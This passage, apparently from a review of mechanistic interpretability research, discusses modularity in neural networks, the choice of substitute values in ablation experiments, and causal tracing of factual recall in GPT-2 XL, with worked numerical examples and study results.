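In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, so grouping neurons was enough to give a strong double dissociation. Only 30% of tanh neurons were this specialised, and ablating them damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. Yang and colleagues had earlier concluded from such neuron-level results that tanh networks lack modular structure. The subspace results show that much of the structure was present in directions not aligned with individual neurons.

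The exact scores depend partly on the search for $Q$. In the softplus networks, the score is slightly lower with linear maps than with rotations, even though every rotation is an allowed linear map and an ideal search would score at least as high with linear maps. The index also uses accuracy, which can hide shared support, as it did with the two reading pathways.

The separation disappears when two tasks share a computation. Saha and colleagues also paired the task of reporting the stronger stimulus with two variants, one that adds a delay and one that adds a cue about which stimuli to attend to. Even with the best settings for the linear map, neither pair scored above about 0.05 in either kind of network. The networks were modular for tasks that have nothing in common, which is a much weaker property than having a module for every task.

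In a second experiment, ten tanh networks each received noisy information about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which to report. A linear map produced a double dissociation, but neither grouping neurons nor rotating the axes did.

| Ablation | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
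| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 percentage points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. This is higher than it sounds, because guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, and an ablation that only reduces the network to guessing can lose at most 37 points. Ablating the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the network does not divide completely into a motion part and a colour part.

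The index kept rising until each subspace had about 15 dimensions. Linear regression gave one direction that predicted the motion signal well ($R^2 = 0.77$) and another that predicted colour almost as well, but ablating either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Searching over subspaces can give false results, so a flexible linear map might create a double dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the motion and colour networks. In this comparison, their learned maps scored 0.26 on average, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Together with the failures on overlapping tasks, this is good evidence that the maps found structure already in the networks.

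Saha and colleagues trained one subspace of Swin-Base, a vision model, to place images with the same content close together, and another to do this for images in the same artistic style. On new images, the nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as those in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 when they restricted the method to rotations, and 1.1 when they restricted it to grouping neurons. Syntax and meaning separated in a similar way in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights, but the ResNet family of vision models showed almost no separation at any level.

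These tests measure retrieval and correlation. The paper's abstract describes content and style, and syntax and semantics, as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the experiments on these models never measure how ablating a subspace affects the model's behaviour, which the discussion proposes as a next step. The results show that one can read content and style out of separate subspaces, which is representational localisation. The only causal evidence comes from the experiments on recurrent networks.

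### Pruning and masking weights

Another way to look for modules is to remove parts of a network and see what it can still do. In *Are neural nets modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, to preserve one function with as few weights as possible. Comparing the masks for two functions shows how far they rely on the same weights. The networks often used different weights for different functions, but they also tended to do so when the function was the same. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers did not use one set of weights for both, so finding the weights that add one pair would not show where the network does addition in general.

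Michaud and colleagues tried to keep one skill and remove another by pruning neurons. Their networks learned to tell whether the number of ones among certain digits in a string was odd or even. Each network had two skills that used separate sets of nine digits, and each skill was built from three simpler ones, so the task itself had separate parts. The researchers scored each neuron by how much ablating it changed the error on skill A, the one they wanted to keep, and removed the lowest-scoring neurons first. They then trained the pruned network on skill A, too briefly for it to learn the skill from scratch, so any recovery meant that some of the mechanism had survived.

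After being pruned as much as possible without losing skill A, many of the networks still had enough of skill B for a little training to recover part of it. The two skills were entangled, even though the task gave no reason for them to be. The amount of entanglement varied greatly with the random initial weights, and in some networks the same pruning removed skill B permanently. A network's modularity can therefore depend on the training run as well as the architecture and the task.

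The same study pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, removing the components that seemed least important for Python worked no better than removing components at random. This suggests that no distinct set of neurons handled Python, since protecting such a set should have helped. The evidence is not decisive, because the importance scores were estimates that correlated only moderately with the effects of actual ablations, and because further training can rebuild a skill after its original neurons are gone.

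### Modularity in language models

Research on the human brain suggests that one network of regions handles the form of language, such as grammar, and that reasoning and knowledge of the world rely on others. This gives some reason to expect a similar division in language models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for it in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They used five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital.

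For each task, researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that reproduces at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carries activations from a different input. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks and 0.11 between functional tasks, and it was also 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. Formal tasks therefore shared little more with each other than with functional tasks, whereas a single language module would make the difference larger.

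Even circuits with low overlap are not fully separate. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.11 share about a fifth of their connections. The average circuits contained only 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections, so randomly chosen circuits of those sizes would have overlaps of around 0.01. The circuits for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, had an overlap of only 0.43. Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, though leaving out the connections common to all circuits reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

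The formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran one task through another task's circuit. They scored how much of the normal performance this preserved as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ the score with only the circuit working normally, and $m_\emptyset$ the score with nothing working normally. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the two kinds of crossing between the groups. Grouping tasks by these scores also put the five formal tasks together. This supports a difference in kind between the mechanisms, but a weak one: a typical circuit for one formal task preserved only about a tenth of the performance on another.

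In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker implies beyond the literal words) share parts. Performance on the two was correlated across 48 language models ($r = 0.68$), but general ability could explain the correlation.

They therefore ran an ablation experiment on 20 of the models. To find units for theory of mind, they compared activity on two kinds of story. In one kind, someone has a false belief, such as where his keys are. In the other, something like a printed bus schedule is out of date, so the story contains false information but no false belief. They zeroed the units whose activity differed most between the two, up to 1% of the model. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units whose activity differed least. Other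 versions used other kinds of story.

On the scale of the statistical model, zeroing the selected units reduced performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics. But these losses were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than in the control condition, which suggests that zeroing almost any 1% of units would have caused most of the damage. Zeroing the selected units also did not clearly spare other abilities. The loss on pragmatics was 0.17 larger than the loss on general language tests, but the 95% interval ran from −0.07 to 0.41, so there may have been no difference. Performance on tracking objects in a story fell about as much as performance on theory of mind.

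Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret the results as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms. The results are also consistent with damage to something that many tasks need. Distinguishing these explanations would take a second ablation that impairs general language and spares theory of mind. The experiment did not include one, so it cannot establish a double dissociation between social reasoning and language.

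### Training that makes networks more modular

Ordinary training does little to keep a network's functions separate. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) describes networks trained to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. A modular solution has four separate channels, but there are vastly more solutions that mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later. Without added pressure towards modularity, the trained networks mixed the inputs.

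They then added random noise to the neurons during training. Noise of the same size everywhere made no difference, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced four separate channels. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an average error of

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{j,k} W_{kj}^2\, |h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of hidden neuron $j$, $W_{kj}$ is the weight from it to output $k$, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ determines how fast the noise grows with activity. If $\alpha = 0$, the activity term disappears and the error depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Rotating the hidden layer leaves this sum unchanged, so mixing costs nothing. If $\alpha$ is 1 or 2, the error also depends on which neurons are active, and in networks with nonlinear neurons this favoured solutions that keep the channels apart.

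The $\alpha = 0$ case is equivalent to weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights, and Qian and colleagues infer that weight decay will do little to make networks modular.

Modularity also depends on the activation function. Qian and colleagues found that their method needed neurons whose output does not level off for large inputs, and that it worked poorly with tanh. This agrees with the experiments by Saha and colleagues, in which softplus networks showed stronger neuron-level modularity. But those softplus networks became modular with noise of constant size, so noise that grows with activity cannot be the only way to produce modularity.

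Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each neuron in a small network a position on a plane and penalised weights more heavily between neurons that were farther apart. Brains also face a constraint on long connections. During training, they also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this lowered the penalty. The networks controlled an agent moving through a grid, and with a strong penalty they divided into one module for each axis of movement. Removing either the distance penalty or the swapping made the networks less modular.

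Stronger noise increased the error in the first study, and a stronger distance penalty moderately reduced the agent's success in the second. Noise also produced modules only when there was enough training data, and the amount needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. Training also cannot separate information that a task requires modules to share. When the agent had to reach one of two keys, both movement modules still used the information about which key was the target, no matter how strong the penalty was.

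These experiments used networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer and tasks that divide neatly, so they say little about whether the same methods would work in a language model. The closest test is by Michaud and colleagues, who added a penalty on whole groups of weights:

$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights $\theta_i$ of one neuron. Because of the square root, the penalty favours removing some neurons entirely over shrinking all of them a little. In the odd-or-even networks, training on skill A with this penalty concentrated the skill in fewer neurons and removed skill B beyond recovery. In Llama-3.2-1B, the penalty slightly reduced accuracy but let the researchers prune more neurons before performance on Python fell sharply. They did not measure the model's other skills, so it is unclear whether the remaining neurons had become specific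 to Python.

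## What does ablation show about a component?

Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled units by setting their activations to zero, whereas Hanna and colleagues replaced the activations of connections with those from a different input. Both methods replace a part's normal contribution with something else, so the measured effect combines the damage from losing the original value with any damage from the substitute. We therefore can't interpret an ablation result without knowing the substitute.

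An ablation experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a component, a set of inputs and a score.
2. Run the intact model on every input and record its outputs.
3. Run it again on the same inputs, overwriting the component's output with the substitute and letting all later components recompute.
4. Average the change in the score.

When the score is a loss (a number that grows as the output gets further from a target), the result is

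$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{A \leftarrow a}(X),\, T)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(M(X),\, T)\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, $M_{A \leftarrow a}(X)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, $T$ is the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. $\Delta$ measures a total effect because later components recompute their outputs.

The target can be the correct answer or the intact model's own prediction. If the target is the correct answer, $\Delta$ is negative for a component that makes the model worse at the task. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the model's own predictions, so the second term is zero and any departure from normal behaviour counts as damage.

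### What to put in the component's place

| Ablation | Substitute $a$ | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Its average output over many inputs | What happens if it adds its usual amount but stops responding to the input? |
| Resample | Its output on another input, drawn at random | What happens if it responds to the wrong input? |
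| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input that differs in one respect | What happens if it gets that one respect wrong? |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the smallest loss | How well could the model do without the component's information? |
| Projection | Its own output, minus the part along one direction | What happens if it loses only what lies along that direction? |

We can write a component's output as its mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to distinguish zero ablation, which removes both terms, from mean ablation, which removes only the deviation. The two methods should therefore give similar results when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under each method in several language models. In five models with near-zero mean activations,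 the correlation between the two sets of accuracy losses was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, it was 0.541.

Counterfactual ablation is another name for activation patching. The matched input shares most of its words with the original, so the substituted activation still carries some information about the original input. Researchers have to design these pairs by hand. For prompts like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", they change the first year to one ending in 01, which makes every two-digit continuation equally valid, but many behaviours have no such convenient match.

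To ablate a direction, we subtract the activation's projection onto it. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If two neurons have activations $h = (5, 0)$ and the ablated direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 3, so $h' = (5, 0) - (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, -2.4)$. Nothing remains along $v$, but the second neuron, which was off, is now at −2.4. A gentler version replaces $h \cdot v$ with $(h - \mu) \cdot v$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation, which sets the activation's position along $v$ to its average instead of zero. Li and Janson also describe the opposite test, which keeps only the part of the activation inside a subspace and sets the rest to a constant. If the behaviour survives, everything relevant was in the subspace.

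### Two components that ablation can misjudge

Suppose a component outputs 10 on every input, and a later unit works only if it receives at least 8. Zero ablation destroys the behaviour, while mean ablation replaces 10 with 10 and changes nothing. The component's output never varies, so it carries no information about the input and can't help the model tell one input from another. Zero ablation shows only that the later unit needs the constant.

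Suppose that a component outputs 0 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 10 when it is plural, and that singular and plural subjects are equally common. Later layers produce "is" if they receive less than 2 and "are" if they receive more than 8. The component's mean output is 5, a value that later layers never received in training, and they happen to produce a comma when they receive it.

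| | Accuracy, constant component | Accuracy, singular/plural component |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Zero ablation | 0% | 50% |
| Mean ablation | 100% | 0% |
| Resample ablation | 100% | 50% |
| Best constant | 100% | 50% |

Without the singular/plural information, the model can score at most 50%, so losing that information lowers accuracy by 50 points. Mean ablation lowers it by another 50 because of how the model reacts to the number 5. Zero ablation gives the right figure here only because the test sentences are balanced. If they all had singular subjects, the component would normally output zero, and zero ablation would change nothing.

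Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant to substitute for a component's output when the model's output is a linear function of that output and the loss is squared distance. Neural networks are usually far from linear, and then the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

### Activations the network never produces

Substitute activations copied from real runs can combine into an abnormal state, even when each value is normal on its own. *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the usual argument for preferring them to zeros or averages, which is that the component only takes values it would actually take on some input. To see how such values can still combine abnormally, suppose two neurons' activations always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur, but taking the first neuron's value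 from one and the second neuron's value from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the shape for every shape except a box lined up with the axes.

They also construct a small network in which an abnormal state produces a misleading result. It has four inputs and three hidden units, and each hidden unit outputs zero if the sum it receives is negative:

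$$u_1 = 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5, \quad u_2 = x_2 - 0.5, \quad u_3 = x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$$

The network classifies an input as A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is inactive on all four. The difference between the average A and the average B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. The first two units are now inactive, and the whole effect comes from the third, which plays no part in the network's normal operation. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses this direction to recognise A.

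Mean ablation fails in the same network. The average of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units. The network therefore doesn't output A for the average, although it does for each of the two inputs.

Grant and colleagues measured similar departures from normal activations in language models under three common kinds of intervention. They stress that many departures are harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers, and that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. They recommend reporting how far the altered activations are from normal ones, repeating the intervention in several contexts, and checking whether it activates units that are otherwise inactive.

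Li and Janson judge a substitute value by whether it gives the rest of the model false information, not by whether it creates a new combination of values. The neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so changing any one of them almost always creates a combination that the network has never produced. A normal value can also give false information, as when resampling replaces a value that encodes a singular subject with one that encodes a plural subject.

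### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information. The false information either makes the model treat the input as a different one, or contradicts the information from other components and leaves later layers with an incoherent mixture.

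Suppose a model relies entirely on one component to choose between two answers, and always gives the correct one a probability of 1. If we removed the component's information and the model adjusted for its absence, it would give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If we replace the component's value with its value from an input with the other answer, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The model loses the same information in both cases, so the extra loss comes entirely from spoofing, where the inserted value misleads the model.

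To keep spoofing as small as possible, optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{A \leftarrow a}(X),\, M(X))\big]$$

Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other substitute that is independent of the input can give a smaller loss. Zero and the mean are constants, and the expected loss from resampling is an average of the losses from constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. If one of these substitutes does more damage than $\Delta$ for $a^*$, the excess must therefore be spoofing.

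They compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary.

| Ablation | Average $\Delta$ | Optimal $\Delta$ as a share of this $\Delta$, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 18% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 89% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect and two thirds of the mean-ablation effect came from the value substituted for its output. The choice of substitute also changes how components rank in importance. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation but only 0.59 for zero ablation, so two researchers using different substitutes could easily pick different heads as the most important.

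Li and Janson also applied the method to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding random noise to the subject's name, as Meng and colleagues do, lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing the name with an optimised constant lowered it to 8.7%. Noise leaves some of the name's information in place. Li and Janson then restored the normal output of some layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6%. With noise, no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore produced large effects in a few places and very small effects elsewhere, which localised recall more clearly than noise did.

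Optimal ablation does not fully remove spoofing. In the singular/plural example, every constant that produces a verb is wrong for half the sentences, because no value means "unknown". The search might also find a constant that activates a mechanism the model does not normally use. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

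Mueller and colleagues ran the main later test in their benchmark, using mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation to search for circuits. They scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, so lower is better. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation scored 0.30, mean ablation 0.29 and counterfactual ablation 0.03. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, optimal ablation scored 0.11, mean ablation 0.21 and counterfactual ablation 0.07.

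Optimal ablation did poorly in these results, but the scoring used counterfactual substitutes, which favours circuits found in the same way, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. To save computation, they also learned the constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson learn both together. A fairer comparison comes from a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly which connections each method found. On a scale where 1 is perfect, mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. Counterfactual ablation therefore lost its large advantage when the circuit was known, but optimal ablation still did no better than mean ablation, which takes much less computation.

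*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the substitute. Several gradient-based methods locate important components well under patching but do much worse when the test sets everything else to zero.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts a part of the weights as unimportant on an input only if ablating it by any amount, partly or fully, leaves the output unchanged, so it avoids choosing a single substitute. The component that always outputs 10 would count as important under this test, because reducing its output to 7 would change the model's output, even though reducing it to 9 would not.

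### What a large effect licenses

Suppose that zeroing one attention head lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 5%. The result shows that, on these prompts and with the rest of the network unchanged, the high probability depends on the head's output being something other than zero. This establishes necessity only relative to that setting and to zero as the replacement. *Thinking Sparks!* similarly treats large zero-ablation effects only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal".

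The result does not show whether the head carries the landmark's identity, marks where the landmark's name ends, or supplies a constant that later layers rely on. Mean ablation can help test the last possibility. If "Seattle" stays at 90% when the head's output is replaced with its average, the model does not need that output to vary with the prompt. Distinguishing the first two possibilities requires inputs that vary the landmark and its position independently.

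Nor does the result show sufficiency or specificity, because the experiment left every other component running and scored only one behaviour.

A small effect is harder to interpret, since other components may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses this in an idealised model. Patching changes only what differs between two inputs, while deleting part of the weights removes the component's whole contribution. When several components carry the same information, the two experiments can therefore give different results that are both correct. A component may still matter even if deleting it has no effect, and a strong patching effect does not show that it is necessary.

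### Random components and unrelated tasks

Most of the damage that Tsvilodub and colleagues measured also appeared when they zeroed control units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, put this kind of comparison into a formula, with randomly chosen components of the same number and type as the control:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{selected}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

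where $\text{acc}$ is accuracy after ablating the random set, after ablating the selected set, and with no ablation. If the intact model scores 90%, the selected ablation reduces this to 30% and the random one to 75%, then necessity is $(75 - 30)/90 = 0.5$. Without the control, we would have credited the selected components with the full 60-point drop.

The correction can be much larger than that. In the study of syntactic agreement, mean ablation of the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance on it by 7.88% on average. Ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with which units the researchers chose.

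The other control is to score the same ablation on unrelated tasks. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that passes both controls. Zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance by 41% on school mathematics problems and 60% on plain arithmetic, but by only 1% on general tasks. With mean ablation, the reductions were 36%, 55% and 1%, so the result did not depend on the substitute. Zeroing five random heads reduced performance by about 6% on the mathematics problems and not at all on arithmetic. This is good evidence that the five selected heads matter for arithmetic in particular, although it doesn't show which step of a calculation they perform or whether any one of them would matter alone.

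Li and Subramani's circuits pass the first control but mostly fail the second. They studied six tasks in five models, built a circuit for each task from the attention heads and MLPs that ranked highest on at least half of the examples, and set the whole circuit to zero. For most tasks, this did more harm than zeroing a matched random set of components. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different method of ranking components. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Two circuits for different tasks built with the same ranking method overlapped more (0.56) than two circuits for the same task built with different methods (0.23).

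Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds specific effects from ablating individual neurons. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, counterfactual ablation of the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to language tasks lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on those tasks and by 0.4 points on tasks from other domains.

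Results for neurons, the finer unit, generalise less well across examples, however. When Li and Subramani ranked components separately for each example, a median of 89% of the top heads and MLPs belonged to the task's overall circuit. The figure for neurons was about 4%, so most of the neurons that mattered for one example of a task did not matter for most of the others.

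## What does causal tracing show about a component?

Ablation damages one component in a working run, while causal tracing repairs one component in a damaged run. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts. They adapted causal mediation analysis, which *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes as a framework for measuring how much individual components of a complex system contribute to an overall effect. Some papers use "causal tracing" for any experiment that copies activations from a working run into a damaged one. Here it means the original version, which uses random noise to damage the run.

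### Three runs of one prompt

GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Tracing one activation takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally. Researchers save every activation and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** Researchers add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, which is enough to make "Seattle" much less likely.
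3. **Restored run.** Researchers add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the activation with its value from the clean run. All later calculations then run as usual.

The restoration effect of an activation $h$ is the probability that returns in the third run:

$$\text{restoration effect} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(\text{Seattle}) - P_*(\text{Seattle})$$

Here $P$ is the probability in the clean run, $P_*$ is the probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}$ is the probability in the corrupted run with $h$ restored. The natural comparison is with the total effect of the noise, $P(\text{Seattle}) - P_*(\text{Seattle})$.

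Suppose, using invented figures, that "Seattle" has a probability of 80% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run, so the noise lowers it by 75 percentage points. GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", which makes "le" the last subject token. If restoring the residual stream at "le" after layer 15 raises the probability to 50%, the restoration effect is 45 points, or 60% of the drop. If restoring it at "is" after the same layer raises the probability only to 6%, the effect is 1 point. The prompt has seven tokens and the model has 48 layers, so a full map of the residual stream takes 7 × 48 = 336 restored runs. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise.

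### One thousand facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of this drop was recovered.

| What they restored | Where | Average restoration effect |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
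| Outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Outputs of ten neighbouring attention blocks | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Outputs of ten neighbouring attention blocks | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | 8.0 points |

The effects cluster at two sites. The late site, at the last token of the prompt, was expected because the model's prediction is computed from that token. The early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token, was the new finding, and MLPs matter much more than attention there.

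These effects can add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a total. If information about Seattle passes through the early site and then the late one, restoring either could bring back the whole answer, and both sites could score 100%.

The MLP result also comes from restoring ten MLPs at a time. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP or attention block, the effect was generally negligible. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates across layers.

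The most effective location varies between facts, which the averages don't show. Choosing the best window of ten MLPs separately for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%. The best single location for all prompts raised it only to 15.0%, though some of that gap comes from picking the highest of many scores. In three examples, the decisive token comes before the last token of the subject: "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player, "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died.

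Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs do anything essential at the early site. They restored the residual stream at one token as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. A restored state could then still affect the answer through attention, but not by changing those MLP outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

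This test is the study's best evidence that the MLPs matter, because it compares the same restored state with and without them. In the low layers, the state seems to identify the landmark but to lack information the model needs for the answer, which the MLPs in the middle layers add. The test has the usual weakness of substituted activations, since it combines a clean state with MLP outputs computed from noise. It also disables all the MLPs at a token together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

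The pattern recurs in other models. Meng and colleagues found it in models from 334 million to 20 billion weights, although the layer with the largest effect differed and attention in the first layers mattered more in the two largest. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in all four models traced. Some of these are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. For LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.917 when only the early MLPs are restored, 0.207 when only the late ones are, and 0.967 when all MLPs are.

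### From restored activations to stored facts

Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLPs store facts about the subject. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has not yet reached "is in downtown" when it processes "le". Any information about Seattle at that token must come from the model's weights. Attention has little effect there, so the MLPs are the likely source.

An earlier proposal compared an MLP to a lookup memory, in which the first weight matrix detects a pattern (the key) and the second returns the associated content (the value). Meng and colleagues combined this proposal with their traces and hypothesised that each middle MLP receives an input that identifies the Space Needle and adds remembered properties to the residual stream. They also proposed that these properties add up over several layers, and that attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last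 token.

The hypothesis fits the traces well, but the traces don't test two of its claims. One is that the weights store facts, whereas the experiments changed only activations. The other is that any one of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact, although restoring a single MLP had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues later tested the storage claim by editing a single MLP. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it has since become standard to locate a behaviour before intervening on it, and researchers editing facts often look for the MLPs that store them, even though tracing scores have proved a poor guide to where edits succeed.

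### Restoring and corrupting answer different questions

Causal tracing restores part of a corrupted run, which tests whether that part is sufficient while the rest of the run is damaged. We can also corrupt part of a clean run, which tests whether that part is necessary while the rest is intact. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric.

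Two miniature circuits show how far the answers can differ. In one, C turns on if either A or B is on (an OR gate), and in the other it needs both (an AND gate). Only C affects the output directly. A, B and C are all on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| Experiment | OR: A or B suffices | AND: C needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Behaviour returns | No change |
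| Restore B in the corrupted run | Behaviour returns | No change |
| Restore C in the corrupted run | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | No change | Behaviour fails |
| Corrupt B in the clean run | No change | Behaviour fails |
| Corrupt C in the clean run | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

Restoring finds all three components in the OR circuit but only C in the AND circuit, and corrupting does the reverse. Someone who only tried restoring on the AND circuit, or only tried corrupting on the OR circuit, would report that C alone was responsible.

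The directions are easy to mix up. The text of the 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* matches the table above, but a figure caption reverses them.

Real components usually fall between an AND gate and an OR gate. In the two-component model $y = 3x_1 + x_2 + b\,x_1x_2$, the loss from corrupting a component exceeds the gain from restoring it by $b$, the strength of the interaction. The pair is more like an AND gate when $b$ is positive and more like an OR gate when it is negative. Running both experiments therefore shows whether a component's effect depends on the state of the others, which neither experiment shows alone.

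Heimersheim and Nanda expect transformers to contain both AND and OR patterns. An attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and two heads that can stand in for each other behave like an OR gate. Causal tracing only restores activations, so it tends to find components that can stand in for each other and miss those that work only in combination. A low restoration effect is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

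### How the set-up moves the peak

The size and location of the peak also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt, how they score the answer, and how many layers they restore at once. Zhang and Nanda varied all three in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts.

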